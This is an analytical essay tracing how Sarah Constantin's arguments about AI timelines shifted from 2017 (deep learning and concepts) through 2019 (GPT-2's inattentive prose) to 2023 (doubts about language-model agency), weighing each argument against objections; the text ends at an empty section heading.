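# How Sarah Constantin's views on AI timelines changed from 2017 to 2023

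## The 2017 position: deep learning follows computing power and lacks concepts

Sarah Constantin is a mathematician and essayist who has written since 2017 about how far machine learning is from human-level intelligence. Constantin earned a first degree at Princeton and, in 2015, a doctorate at Yale in applied harmonic analysis, which breaks signals and images into simpler parts. Jobs in machine learning at Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics followed. The 2017 essays appeared on the blog Otium. In a later newsletter, *Rough Diamonds*, Constantin also lists a job at Nanotronics, a company that built AI-controlled factories.

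In 2017 some well-informed people expected that scaling deep learning would soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Constantin disagreed. AGI, or "strong AI" in her 2017 essays, is AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and scaling means improving a system by increasing its computing power, data and size without changing its basic method. The essays concern AI timelines, which are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level, usually human-level general ability, but they seldom give dates.

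### Images and speech

In *Performance Trends in AI*, a January 2017 post, Constantin gathered benchmark scores from several fields to see how much deep learning had improved on earlier methods. She compared the improvement with each field's existing trend. If a field was already improving quickly and continues at the same pace after a new method arrives, the method has sustained the trend but not beaten it.

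Deep learning did beat the trend in image recognition. Accuracy on ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into categories, jumped in 2012 with the winning entry of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Speech recognition jumped in 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with the statistical models that the field already used. By 2016 Microsoft had reduced the error rate on a standard set of phone conversations to 6.3% of words. Constantin still thought machines were far from human accuracy, and a year later the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) reached much the same view in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. Brundage had given a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017, and marked the forecast false, mainly because of noise, accents and conversations with several speakers.

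Constantin first wrote that progress on ImageNet was levelling off, then added a correction at the top of the post. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so raw gains have to shrink as a system gets close to it. The negative logarithm of the error rate is a better measure. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy halves the errors, and so does going from 98% to 99%, so both gains are the same size on this measure. ImageNet results measured this way improved roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012, and did not level off.

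It does not disappear on MNIST, an older test of handwritten digit recognition, for which Constantin gave error rates from 1998 onward. The right-hand column below shows the corrected measure, which is the number of times the error halved between one rate and the next (the base-2 logarithm of their ratio).

| Years after 1998 | Best error rate | Halvings since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | – |
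| 5 | 0.40% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.39% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.23% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.21% | 0.13 |

In the first five years, the error fell at a rate that would halve it about every six years. Over the next fifteen, it fell from 0.4% to 0.21%, a rate that would halve it every sixteen years. The last date is approximate, since Constantin was writing less than twenty years after 1998, but a somewhat shorter interval would not change the conclusion that progress slowed even on the corrected measure. The slowdown was uneven. Most of the later gain came between the tenth and fifteenth years, at almost the pace of the first five, and the final step was a difference of two images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Constantin suggested that MNIST and ImageNet might both be close to the limits of deep learning, but MNIST is poor evidence about those limits because only 21 errors remained.

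### Games, translation and language

In chess and Go, Constantin found no clear gain over trend. Both use Elo ratings, which summarize each player's results as a single number. If players A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the ratio of A's expected score to B's is 10^((E_A − E_B)/400), so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. For example, if a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points every few years, each gain multiplies its odds by 10^(200/400), or about 3.2, taking them from 1:1 to 3.2:1, then 10:1, then 32:1.

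Constantin reproduced Brundage's graph of the Elo rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, against its hardware. Exponential growth in hardware produced only a roughly linear rise in rating, or less. Yet Constantin summed up games by writing that "you get out what you put in". The remark fits the graph if ratings are converted to odds, because a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But doubling the computing power doubles the odds only if it adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120, Elo points. Constantin did not estimate how many points each doubling added, so the claim of "roughly linear" returns in games is loose.

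Chess engines' ratings had risen in a fairly straight line for decades without deep learning. The only deep-learning engine Constantin cited, Matthew Lai's Giraffe of 2015, was rated 2412, about the level of the late 1990s, though Constantin allowed that such engines might improve with tuning. The figures in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which run from 1984 to 2018, confirm the straight line but qualify Constantin's claim that hardware caused the single visible jump, in 2008. The Swedish association that keeps the ratings did switch to a faster computer then, but it seems to have added a stronger program at the same time, and other rating lists jumped without changing their machines.

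AlphaGo was notably stronger than earlier Go programs, but it also used far more hardware and data. Constantin agreed with Brundage that these extra resources made its strength less surprising. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The win is consistent with Constantin's January assessment, which concerned how much of AlphaGo's strength came from added resources.

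The evidence from arcade games was ambiguous because there was no record from before deep learning to compare it with. Researchers score programs on old Atari games on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional tester is 100%. Constantin saw a trend that looked exponential, and Brundage later supplied figures that help separate the effect of computing power from that of method. The best median score across games was about 150% in 2016. In 2017 it reached 434% with Ape-X, which used a lot of computing power, while the best system with resources like those of the 2016 papers reached 223%. On those numbers, roughly a quarter of the rise needed no extra computing power, and the rest came with the extra computing power Ape-X used.

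The evidence on translation was unclear. The usual measure, BLEU, scores from 0 to 1 how much a machine's words and phrases overlap with a reference translation. In the OpenMT contest, the top score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012. Google's 2016 neural system scored 0.404 into French and 0.263 into German, within the range the firm Tilde had reached by 2012. But human judges rated Google's neural translations much better than the old ones. Scores from different language pairs and test sets are hard to compare, and Constantin left open whether neural networks had raised BLEU scores at all.

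Programs had improved steadily at word analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance test, until they did about as well as the average applicant, and none of them used deep learning. Neural networks were first used for question answering in 2014, and they did not do much better than the best models of 2013. The best system for recognising paraphrases used matrix factorization, an older statistical technique. Constantin speculated that deep learning might suit images and sounds better than symbols, because the networks used for images resemble the brain's sensory cortex.

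### What the trends were evidence for

Constantin concluded only that gains track computing power and give no sign that current methods lead to general AI. The jumps in image and speech recognition were the most suggestive evidence to the contrary, but it was unclear whether they went beyond what extra processing power would have produced. Constantin had also found no figures on how well systems carry what they learn from one domain to another, the ability that matters most for generality. Whether deep learning could ever be general was "perhaps a more theoretical question". Constantin still credited deep learning with improving narrow AI across many kinds of problem, and thought far-superhuman ability was most likely in game-like domains.

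The claim that deep learning follows computing power is too strong for image recognition. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a later analysis, the computing power needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner fell 44-fold in the years after 2012, while better chips cut costs 11-fold. Better algorithms contributed more than better hardware, at least for reaching that level of accuracy.

The second half depends on one's view of general intelligence. Computing power was growing fast, so if performance rises with it, the January graphs are encouraging to someone who thinks general intelligence is more of the same, but irrelevant to someone who thinks something is missing. The graphs don't show which view is right. Constantin held the second, and explained why in an aside about a program that played the Atari game Breakout. The program had discovered the best strategy, which is to tunnel through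 the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. But it moved its paddle in erratic jerks instead of going to where the ball would land, so Constantin inferred that it had no grasp of the law of reflection, and called this "*creative* learning but not *conceptual* learning". The jerks are weak evidence, because a program rewarded only for its score loses nothing by moving erratically as long as it reaches the ball in time. Constantin's next essay was about the distinction between creative and conceptual learning.

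### The argument from concepts

In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, published in February 2017, Constantin argued that if strong AI arrives in a reasonably short time, "less than a hundred years from now or something like that", it will be because of a conceptual breakthrough and not merely because existing deep learning was scaled up and gradually modified. This conditional claim does not predict whether strong AI will arrive within a hundred years, and a breakthrough the following year would have been consistent with it.

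Constantin classed past breakthroughs as major or minor. The major advances were neural networks (1957) and backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors (1986, corrected in the post to 1974). The minor ones were new network designs such as LSTMs (1997), convolutional networks (1998) and neural Turing machines (2016). Constantin thought it very unlikely that strong AI would come without at least minor advances. That is a low bar, since the transformer, the design behind today's large language models (networks trained to predict text), came out later in 2017 and would seem to count as a minor advance. The wait for a breakthrough also need not be long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule of thumb that the wait for the next such advance will be about as long as the time since the last. Nine years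 after the transformer, that gives a middle estimate of nine more years and a one-in-four chance of three or less.

In the post, Constantin claimed only "that I don't think we're done". Constantin accepted that strong AI was possible in principle and that researchers might well build it with new ideas. Some were already working on candidates, such as program induction, in which a machine infers a program from examples. Constantin also accepted that narrow AI might matter a great deal to the economy and to culture, and admired the people who worked on deep learning.

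Constantin's argument starts with logic. People can reason from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal". Propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", cannot express this inference because it treats each sentence as a unit with no parts. The inference needs predicate logic, which adds the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" so that people can use it to describe objects. Constantin then drew on the writer David Chapman's *Probability theory does not extend logic*, which argues that probability theory extends propositional logic to uncertain cases, but that nobody has a general way of extending it to predicate logic. Since machine learning basically fits probabilities to data, a gap in probability theory would also be a gap in machine learning.

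"All men are mortal" is not the best example here, because it concerns the properties of one object at a time. Chapman grants that probability theory can handle such generalisations in practice. One writes the probability of being mortal given being a man, and readers understand that both properties belong to the same creature. The trouble starts with relations among several objects. In Chapman's example, a monster in a dark cave may eat the explorer, and the notation cannot keep track of which object is the monster, which is the cave and which is the explorer.

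Constantin's deeper worry was where the objects come from. Suppose the data are black-and-white images of 64×64 pixels. Each image is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a program can group images whose lists are close together and label some of the groups "men". If the camera is upgraded to 128×128 pixels, each new image is a list of 16,384 numbers. The old measure of distance can't compare a short list with a long one, and groups formed from the new data may not pick out the same men, so any statement about "all men" may fail. Constantin called a cluster of data points that are similar on some measure, such as images close to a stick figure, a *percept*. Constantin used *concept* for a category, such as "man", that behaves properly when the form of the data changes.

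Constantin's view of concepts had already changed by 2017. *What's a good ontology?* (Constantin, 2015) treated concepts as clusters, which were better or worse depending on how cleanly they separated and how well they served a goal, and listed robustness under a change of categories as a research problem. By 2017 Constantin thought this account described only high-level percepts, and wrote, "I really don't know what concepts are."

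The argument depends more on the pixel example than on the logic. Given a list of all men, "all men are mortal" is just a very long "and": Socrates is mortal, and Plato is mortal, and so on. Probability theory can handle that, even for an endless list, by taking the limit as the list grows, but it doesn't supply the list. Constantin quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system has to infer from raw pixels that objects exist. Russell added that a system can do this if it has a probabilistic model of how worlds are made of objects and how objects produce pixels. So the open question in 2017 was whether a machine could learn such a model for itself, which is narrower than whether probability and objects can be combined at all.

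### From "nobody knows how" to "networks will not"

Constantin extended the argument to neural networks by treating them as restricted probability models. Each node in a network combines the numbers it receives, according to weights on its connections, and passes on the result. If every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, the network is a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior over the weights and updates it as data come in. Ordinary training keeps only the best-fitting values, so a neural network is a simplified Bayesian model. If nobody knows how to handle predicate statements with Bayesian models in general, then nobody knows how to do it with neural networks.

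Special cases are often easier than general ones, though. Constantin accepted a version of this point from a commenter, Thomas Colthurst, who noted that certain algorithms provably work in networks without loops but not in Bayesian models generally. She left open whether predicate statements might also be more tractable in the restricted setting.

A larger gap in the argument so far is that it shows only that researchers cannot write down how concepts work, not that a network cannot acquire them in training. Constantin acknowledged this. She wrote that anyone who thinks concepts are necessary and current methods suffice must believe that networks will work out how to represent objects "somehow under the hood", without humans understanding how. For example, a robot learning to cross a room might form the concept of a chair, or even learn the rule that things fall when dropped. Constantin was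 sceptical and gave two reasons.

Constantin gave two reasons for doubting that very large networks would produce AI "by accident". The first was that image recognition, the great success of deep learning, was built on human understanding. Researchers knew that natural images are mostly smooth and that certain mathematical building blocks describe them efficiently, and convolutional networks exploit much the same fact. By analogy, someone would have to understand concepts before building a network that learns them. The second reason came from drug discovery, a field in which Constantin has also worked. Bigger screening programmes and more molecular data have not reliably led to more successful drugs. Getting AI by accident from very large networks seemed as unlikely to Constantin as getting a cure for cancer by accident from very large biological datasets.

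The drug analogy only partly fits deep learning. Someone who tests a million compounds for an effect will find many that appear to work by chance, a problem Constantin identified as multiple hypothesis testing, and each follow-up trial is slow and expensive. A predictive network can be checked more easily because its developers can immediately test it on fresh data, where patterns that were only chance will fail. More data therefore helps a network in a way that more compounds may not help a drug search. The analogy does not address whether the patterns that survive amount to concepts.

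A contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong objected in April 2017 that Constantin had offered little tangible evidence that networks fail to learn concepts, and that the argument seemed to rest on people's inability to express concepts mathematically. The contributor asked what results would be surprising if Constantin were right, and suggested some. Researchers had averaged an image-generating network's internal codes for faces with glasses and for faces without, and could then add glasses to a new face by arithmetic on its code. Another network, trained on flat pictures of faces, had picked out rotation as a separate factor, though nobody had built three dimensions into it. OpenAI had just reported a network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable.

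These results count against the idea that networks learn nothing more abstract than resemblance between pixels, but they do not quite meet Constantin's definition of a concept. The direction that stands for "glasses" belongs to one network trained on one image format, and none of the results showed that it carries over to another format. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that such features fit the task at hand and transfer to other tasks mostly by luck. But the definition is demanding, and Constantin had named no experiment that would show a network meeting it. The objector proposed settling in advance which problems require concepts, and warned against redefining the word each time a network solved one. In early 2017 nobody had such a list, and the weak step in the argument remained a matter of judgement. Later, much larger language models would make that judgement far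 harder to defend.

By October the emphasis had moved from what networks represent to how they think. In *Distinctions in types of thought*, Constantin (2017) guessed that they do the kind of thing people do in "effortless flow", such as recognising patterns. She doubted that they would be much good at reasoning, but again said she did not believe this was impossible for machines.

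## The 2019 position: GPT-2 writes like a person who is not paying attention

Constantin had guessed that networks would not be much good at reasoning. GPT-2, which could write whole pages of prose, was a better test of that guess than the image networks of 2017, because sorting photographs takes little reasoning. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a large language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters and trained on more than ten times as much data. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use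 it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released a much smaller version at once and one with 345 million parameters in May.

Constantin responded later in February with *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She called GPT-2 "disturbingly good" and wrote about OpenAI's published samples and what people could infer from them, leaving the machine learning aside. The essay is mostly about readers and gives no forecast of when machines might reach general intelligence.

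### What skimming misses

OpenAI's samples included imitations of a science press release, a news story about stolen nuclear material, celebrity gossip, a fantasy novel and a school essay on the American Civil War. They all looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them, and she thought she would not have noticed that a machine had written them, but they stopped making sense when she read with focus.

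The best-known sample continues a human-written opening about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their horn, though "Ovid" has nothing to do with horns, and in the next sentence they have four horns each. The origin proposed later for unicorns is circular, because it begins with a human meeting a unicorn. The blog post *GPT-2* (2019) reproduces the whole sample, which contains other errors that Constantin did not list. For example, the unicorns are previously unknown to science, yet their discoverer solves a mystery almost two centuries old.

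In GPT-2's *Lord of the Rings* sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In another sample, about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists reconstruct his brain with tissue from his upper chest, and a human brain measures about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of its real size. Constantin also objected to a passage in which GPT-2 described itself, because it used "that is" to link a sentence about having no task-specific training data to one about having no explicit rules, which is a different claim. This example is weaker than the others, since human writers often misuse "that is" too.

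OpenAI had reported similar failures, including fires that burned under water and sudden changes of topic. Constantin agreed that this was not human-level writing, and said she was not trying to diminish the achievement. She argued that GPT-2 could already pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A judge on autopilot isn't trying, which makes the test much easier to pass. The samples were also hand-picked. The unicorn story took ten tries, and OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones.

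Constantin's evidence for the claim was mostly her own experience. She saw through a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but she lost focus on one about video games, which looked fine to her. She suggested testing whether people detect machine text better when their brain waves show concentration. She also mentioned a few acquaintances who could not find anything wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws. They fit her argument less well than she implied, because they were presumably paying attention and still missed the errors.

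Skimmers may also miss the errors for a reason that has little to do with how GPT-2 works. People often overlook a doubled "the" because they read what the writer must have meant, and they may overlook a unicorn's four horns in the same way, by imagining a sensible scene that the text doesn't describe. If so, failing to notice a contradiction is quite different from producing one. Yet Constantin told a commenter that unfocused people are "probably doing something very similar to a bot", which is a claim about how people think, not only about what they overlook. To support it, she needed examples of people who talk or write like GPT-2.

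### Babbling

Constantin drew partly on the economist Robin Hanson, whose post *Better Babblers* she quoted at length. After eighteen years of grading student essays, Hanson thought the median student learned mainly "low order correlations", meaning which words go together and which combinations have pleasant associations. His evidence came from exam questions that students who understand the subject answer differently from students who go by which words usually appear together. Most students got these questions wrong. Hanson called talk that relies on these correlations "babbling", and heard it in polite conversation, inspirational lectures and pundits' remarks on quantum mechanics. Babbling has meaning and can be entertaining or comforting, but ignorant audiences often think it shows deeper understanding than it does.

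The comparison with GPT-2 is looser than it sounds, because GPT-2 used far more than the last few words to choose the next one, which is how it kept to a subject and a genre for a page. But Hanson's exam question is a good way to tell babbling from understanding, because the two lead to different answers. The contradictions Constantin found also help distinguish the two. For example, a phrase about dusk fits at the end of a battle scene, and only someone keeping track of the time would see that it was wrong.

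Constantin also concluded from her own experience that people can lack whatever IQ and mathematics tests measure and still "seem smart" in conversation. She had interviewed job applicants who all struck her as bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematics problem. Those who solved it had not seemed any brighter in conversation. She had taught schoolteachers whose tests showed they were very bad at formal mathematical reasoning, but who were witty and engaging after hours. She found the personal blogs of intellectually disabled people as funny and creative as anyone else's.

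A commenter objected that most people treat math as a separate skill and reason informally about everything else, so failing at it shows little about their general intelligence. Constantin answered that she meant arithmetic. The teachers generally could not add fractions, and most applicants with advanced degrees in biology could not tell which of two probabilities was larger. She regarded arithmetic and following a chain of argument as central to what separates humans from almost all other mammals.

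Other commenters doubted the observation. One found it "shocking" that Constantin could not judge intelligence from casual conversation. This commenter recalled forming impressions of new classmates within a day or so that later matched the school's test results, with only a few big misses, but acknowledged that memory is selective. Another had met people who seemed slow, sometimes immediately, and whose later behaviour confirmed it. Constantin conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was "more universal than it is". She suspected that some people ask probing questions, whereas she avoids topics that might cause discomfort when she is only trying to be friendly.

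Her explanation saves part of the argument, because if people reveal their reasoning only when asked, pleasant conversation can go on without much reasoning, as she had said. But it does not explain why some people immediately seem slow. The job interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because applicants who reach an interview have usually been chosen for making a good impression, so an interviewer would notice little difference between them.

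The essay concludes that GPT-2 was good enough to fool people who were not concentrating, including Constantin, which alarmed her because it would make manipulation easier. It also concludes that a convincing style does not require human intelligence, if that means the ability to tell whether arguments make sense. GPT-2's fluency was therefore no sign that it could reason, and its contradictions were some evidence that it could not. The essay's title goes further than this argument supports, because being a general intelligence depends on what someone is able to do, and a person who is skimming can start concentrating at any moment. Nothing in the samples suggested that GPT-2 could do the same.

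When readers fail to follow a passage, they often assume that it is true and that the fault is theirs. Constantin recommended that they instead treat it as if they had never read it, a habit she called "default to null", and she hoped that GPT-2 would encourage this habit.

### From concepts to deliberate reasoning

Constantin linked the GPT-2 essay to her October 2017 post, *Distinctions in types of thought*, which followed the psychologist William James in separating effortless thinking from effortful attention. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical mistake automatically, while a beginner has to search for it. In a well-known experiment, people using effortful attention to count the passes in a basketball game fail to see a gorilla on the court, which would have taken no effort to notice.

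Her doubt about machine reasoning came from a further distinction, between being aware of something and merely responding to it. People with blindsight can guess where an object is much better than chance while sincerely reporting that they see nothing. Constantin was fairly sure that machine-learning systems always worked this way, since they did not distinguish between information inside and outside awareness. She thought that effortful attention in people requires awareness, and that systematic reasoning usually involves effortful attention, so systems without awareness would probably reason badly. She also did not count what classic planning programs do as reasoning, because they follow procedures that programmers wrote.

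The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Constantin wrote that she did not know whether these requirements hold in principle or only in practice. Birds need feathers to fly but aeroplanes don't, and a machine might likewise reason without anything like human awareness. One reader objected along these lines that only a system's outputs matter, not how it produces them. Someone in the same discussion answered that the method matters as evidence, because a machine that solves problems much as people do is more likely to be as general as people are.

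Another reader thought researchers had already tried all the parts of intelligence, but not at a large enough scale or well enough combined. Constantin replied that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet simulated deliberative thinking or awareness, but that this view was "not that strongly held". The reader then pointed to a network that answered questions about pictures, such as what shape the red object was. Constantin noticed that its trainers had supplied both the correct answers and the programs for working them out. She said it had learned to recognise patterns in examples of reasoning. People learn from what others say and do, without access to the procedures others use in their heads. The reader called her reply weaseling out of the evidence, but it does set a usable standard, that a system should learn to reason from ordinary words and behaviour.

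GPT-2's training met that condition, since it consisted of ordinary web pages, and some of the results suggested more than a grasp of style. OpenAI tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" could grammatically be either object. GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training on the task, about halfway between guessing (50%) and human performance (at least 92%). The previous record was 63.7%. Word associations may explain some of GPT-2's score. Constantin set the machine learning aside and did not discuss the test, but it bears more directly on reasoning than the feel of a press release does.

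In February 2017, Constantin argued that AI lacked concepts, which, unlike percepts, hold when the form of the data changes. In her 2019 essay on GPT-2, she said instead that it lacked effortful attention and the explicit reasoning that depends on it, which she described as "generally beyond ML's current capabilities". She neither withdrew the earlier argument nor used it. The new argument was easier to check because anyone could look for contradictions in a page of text, while there was no agreed test for whether a network had formed a concept. Later reasoning models would give people far more to examine.

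In January 2017, Constantin had wondered whether deep learning suited images and sounds better than symbols. GPT-2 was awkward for that speculation because it was a deep network that produced long stretches of plausible English. Her October 2017 post had already classed a fluent speaker's ear for grammar as effortless, so counting fluent prose as pattern recognition fit a distinction that predated GPT-2, even if it could look like changing the standard after the fact.

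### Scott Alexander's reading of the same samples

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, looked at the same *Lord of the Rings* sample in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) and was more impressed. From a prompt that mentioned only Legolas, Gimli and some orcs, GPT-2 had added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and written a battle followed by speeches about remembrance. Alexander agreed that the details were a mess. The story read to him like a dream, with characters coming and going for no reason and the number of Rings varying between one and two.

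Alexander thought the likeness was no coincidence. On the theory he favoured, the brain builds a model of the world so that it can constantly predict what its senses will deliver next. Sensory input corrects these predictions while a person is awake, but in a dream they continue uncorrected, much as GPT-2 continues from its prompt. He gave several possible reasons why this should produce dream logic, the simplest being that weak prediction machines produce dreamlike output. Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of predicting text, and so the first to fail.

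Alexander and Constantin disagreed about what the errors meant. Alexander's view implied that the four-horned unicorn came from a predictor that was not yet good enough, and that a better one would make fewer such mistakes, while Constantin's implied that the model lacked another kind of thinking. *GPT-2* summarized the thesis behind Alexander's posts on the model as the claim that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so further progress in prediction would lead to general intelligence. It rejected that thesis, arguing that text which really intervenes in human affairs has to come from a social actor with interests of its own.

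The evidence available in 2019 slightly favoured Alexander's view. OpenAI reported that the full GPT-2 produced coherent text more easily than the version with 345 million parameters, and expected more computing power and data to bring further gains on language tasks. This showed that coherence improved with size, but not how far it would improve. Alexander's account also had a gap. He dropped a string of random words into one of his sentences and remarked that the reader's prediction would fail and "call on higher level functions" to recover. Those functions sound much like what Constantin called effortful attention, and Alexander did not explain whether they were more prediction or something else.

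One of Constantin's commenters divided intelligence into perception, action and reasoning, and thought GPT-2 had reached only the first. The commenter estimated that AGI might be about 75 years away if scaling up statistical methods could achieve the other two, and much further away if it could not, and leaned towards the longer estimate. Constantin's essay was consistent with either, since it described only what machine learning could not do at the time.

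In September 2019 the website Skynet Today republished Constantin's essay. OpenAI had been releasing GPT-2 in stages, and press coverage had grown more fearful. The editors wrote that the essay applied equally to the larger versions. This was a safe claim, because the samples Constantin had read in February already came from the largest version.

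## The 2023 position: capable language models, but no agents soon

Four years after GPT-2, public debate had shifted from whether machines could write to whether they might kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* (2023), more than 2,000 people had signed it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had replied in Time that it asked for too little. In April 2023, Constantin published an essay in *Rough Diamonds* titled *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, using a common term for people who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity.

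Constantin agreed with the doomers that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard, and that machine superintelligence would be a very bad thing to build. She was also impressed by large language models, and in a magazine article later that year she called GPT-4's results on programming problems and the bar exam even more impressive than GPT-3's reliably sensible prose. But she denied that such models were turning into the dangerous kind of AI. In *Rethinking AI* (2024), she described this argument as resting mostly on doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even whatever lets an animal survive.

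Constantin thought language models lacked agency, the capacity to pursue a goal persistently by reasoning about the consequences of one's own actions. The Deep Dish, a blog that credits her essay with the point that agency makes people both powerful and dangerous, contrasts an agent with a chatbot or a pocket calculator, which may solve problems very well but does nothing until someone gives it a problem. GPT-4's ability to pass the bar exam therefore did not contradict her argument. She held that agency requires a world model, causal reasoning and goals that persist when the agent's ontology changes, and that nobody knew how to build machines able to "pursue goals coherently and persistently".

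### World models and latent agency

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they affect one another. A system without one may still encode a lot of information about which words go together, which would explain errors like GPT-2 describing morning mist and then dusk.

A reader on LessWrong agreed that AGI needs a world model but doubted that anyone could tell whether an AI had one. Researchers cannot point to the weights that make up a world model, any more than they can point to the neurons that make up consciousness. The reader concluded that people should act as if AGI were near, as someone walking towards a cliff in the dark should test the ground at each step. This opacity is also a problem for Constantin's view, since she could not look inside GPT-4 to confirm that it lacked a world model. But a model's behaviour gives some evidence of whether it has one,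 as the errors in GPT-2's stories did.

The same reader thought a model might have an unused capacity for agency. The reader argued that an AI need not start with a goal, that one able to act as an agent will do so when a prompt calls for it, and that ChatGPT already did something like this when users asked it to plan. Another reader objected that a prompt may require agency to be carried out well even if the model has none, and that if Constantin was right, the model would do the task badly. The first reader then conceded that current models were probably incapable of agency and limited the claim to future ones.

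AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 break an objective into smaller tasks, put them in order and carry them out, provided a new test case. It became very popular with programmers that spring, but it tended to get distracted or stuck in loops and had achieved little. A system without much agency would behave this way if prompted to act like an agent, so AutoGPT's performance supports Constantin's view of the models of April 2023. It is much weaker evidence of how long the fault would last, because this was the program's first version and people had only just begun to improve it.

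### Learning causes from passive data

An agent has to work out what will happen if it does one thing and not another. Constantin wrote that this "requires counterfactual, causal reasoning", and she doubted that a system could learn it by passively taking in data. One reader defended her with the example of wind and trees, which a few made-up numbers make exact. Suppose the wind blows on half of all days and the trees sway on exactly those days. An observer who only watches will find that the two always occur together, which fits the theory that trees make wind just as well as the theory that wind moves trees. Now let someone shake the trees by hand on days chosen at random. The wind still blows on only half of those days:

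P(wind | sway) = 1, but P(wind | do(sway)) = 1/2

The "do" marks something a person has made happen rather than observed. An observer can't get the second number from observation without a further assumption, such as that causes come before their effects.

The difficulty is real for a camera pointed at trees, but it is less severe for a language model, because the model's training text is full of reports by people who did things and saw what followed, and of sentences that state what causes what. For example, a model can read that shaking a tree does not cause wind. Whether it can apply such knowledge to its own actions is a separate question, and Constantin's argument depends on the answer.

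Another reader doubted that people have causal reasoning built in, since they so often mistake correlation for causation. The reader's example was a baseball player who kept wearing odd socks because he had once played well in them. The reply was that people can use an idea without being able to explain it. Someone who catches a ball is in effect solving differential equations, but may be hopeless at solving them on paper. That seems right, and so the objection doesn't refute Constantin's requirement, which was only for the ability to use causal reasoning.

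The most practical objection was that video games could cheaply supply the data that passive training lacks, because a program that plays a game acts and then sees the result. Developers had already trained AIs this way on multiplayer games. Constantin had expected that if AIs were trained this way at all, they would be robots, and she thought companies would not pay for it because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot that learned would cost more than one running fixed instructions. Chatbots were an easier way to make money. Games avoid these costs, which greatly weakens the claim that nobody would gather the right kind of data. But it is unclear whether what a program learns about causes in a game carries over to anything else. The Breakout program Constantin discussed in 2017 shows that a high score does not require understanding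 how balls bounce.

### Goals that survive a change of ontology

An ontology change is a change in the basic categories or data format in which a system describes the world. Constantin's 2017 example of the camera with more pixels presented this difficulty as a problem for a machine's concepts. In 2023 she applied it to a machine's goals. A goal has to be stated in some set of categories. If those categories change and the system cannot identify its goal in the new ones, it will stop pursuing that goal or start pursuing something else.

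She gave the example of a chess engine trained on only one representation of the game, which would generally be unable to transfer its knowledge to another. An engine might receive the position as 768 yes-or-no values, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. It could not use a photograph of the same position, which is a much longer list of brightness values. A person has the same goal, checkmating the opponent's king, whether playing from a wooden board, a printed diagram or moves called aloud.

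One reader answered that it isn't difficult to join a vision network to a chess network and have the pair play from pictures. Another replied that this makes two AIs with a translator between them, and that the chess engine still cannot read an image. The reply is correct about the engine, but it is not obvious why we should judge the engine rather than the whole system. Brains have specialised parts too, and a third reader pointed out that no single neuron has goals in the world. Who built the translator matters more. If a programmer did, then the programmer noticed that the format had changed and worked out how to keep the goal the same, which is the ability Constantin said was missing. A machine that could build the connection itself when it met a new format would satisfy her requirement, however many networks it contained.

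The first reader's translation example was better. Systems could translate between two languages without having seen any direct translations between them, so they had learned something that was not tied to one pair, and no engineer had to write a converter for the new pair. But the systems had already seen plenty of both languages, while an agent in Constantin's sense has to handle entirely new descriptions of the world while keeping its goal.

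### Who would make the missing advance

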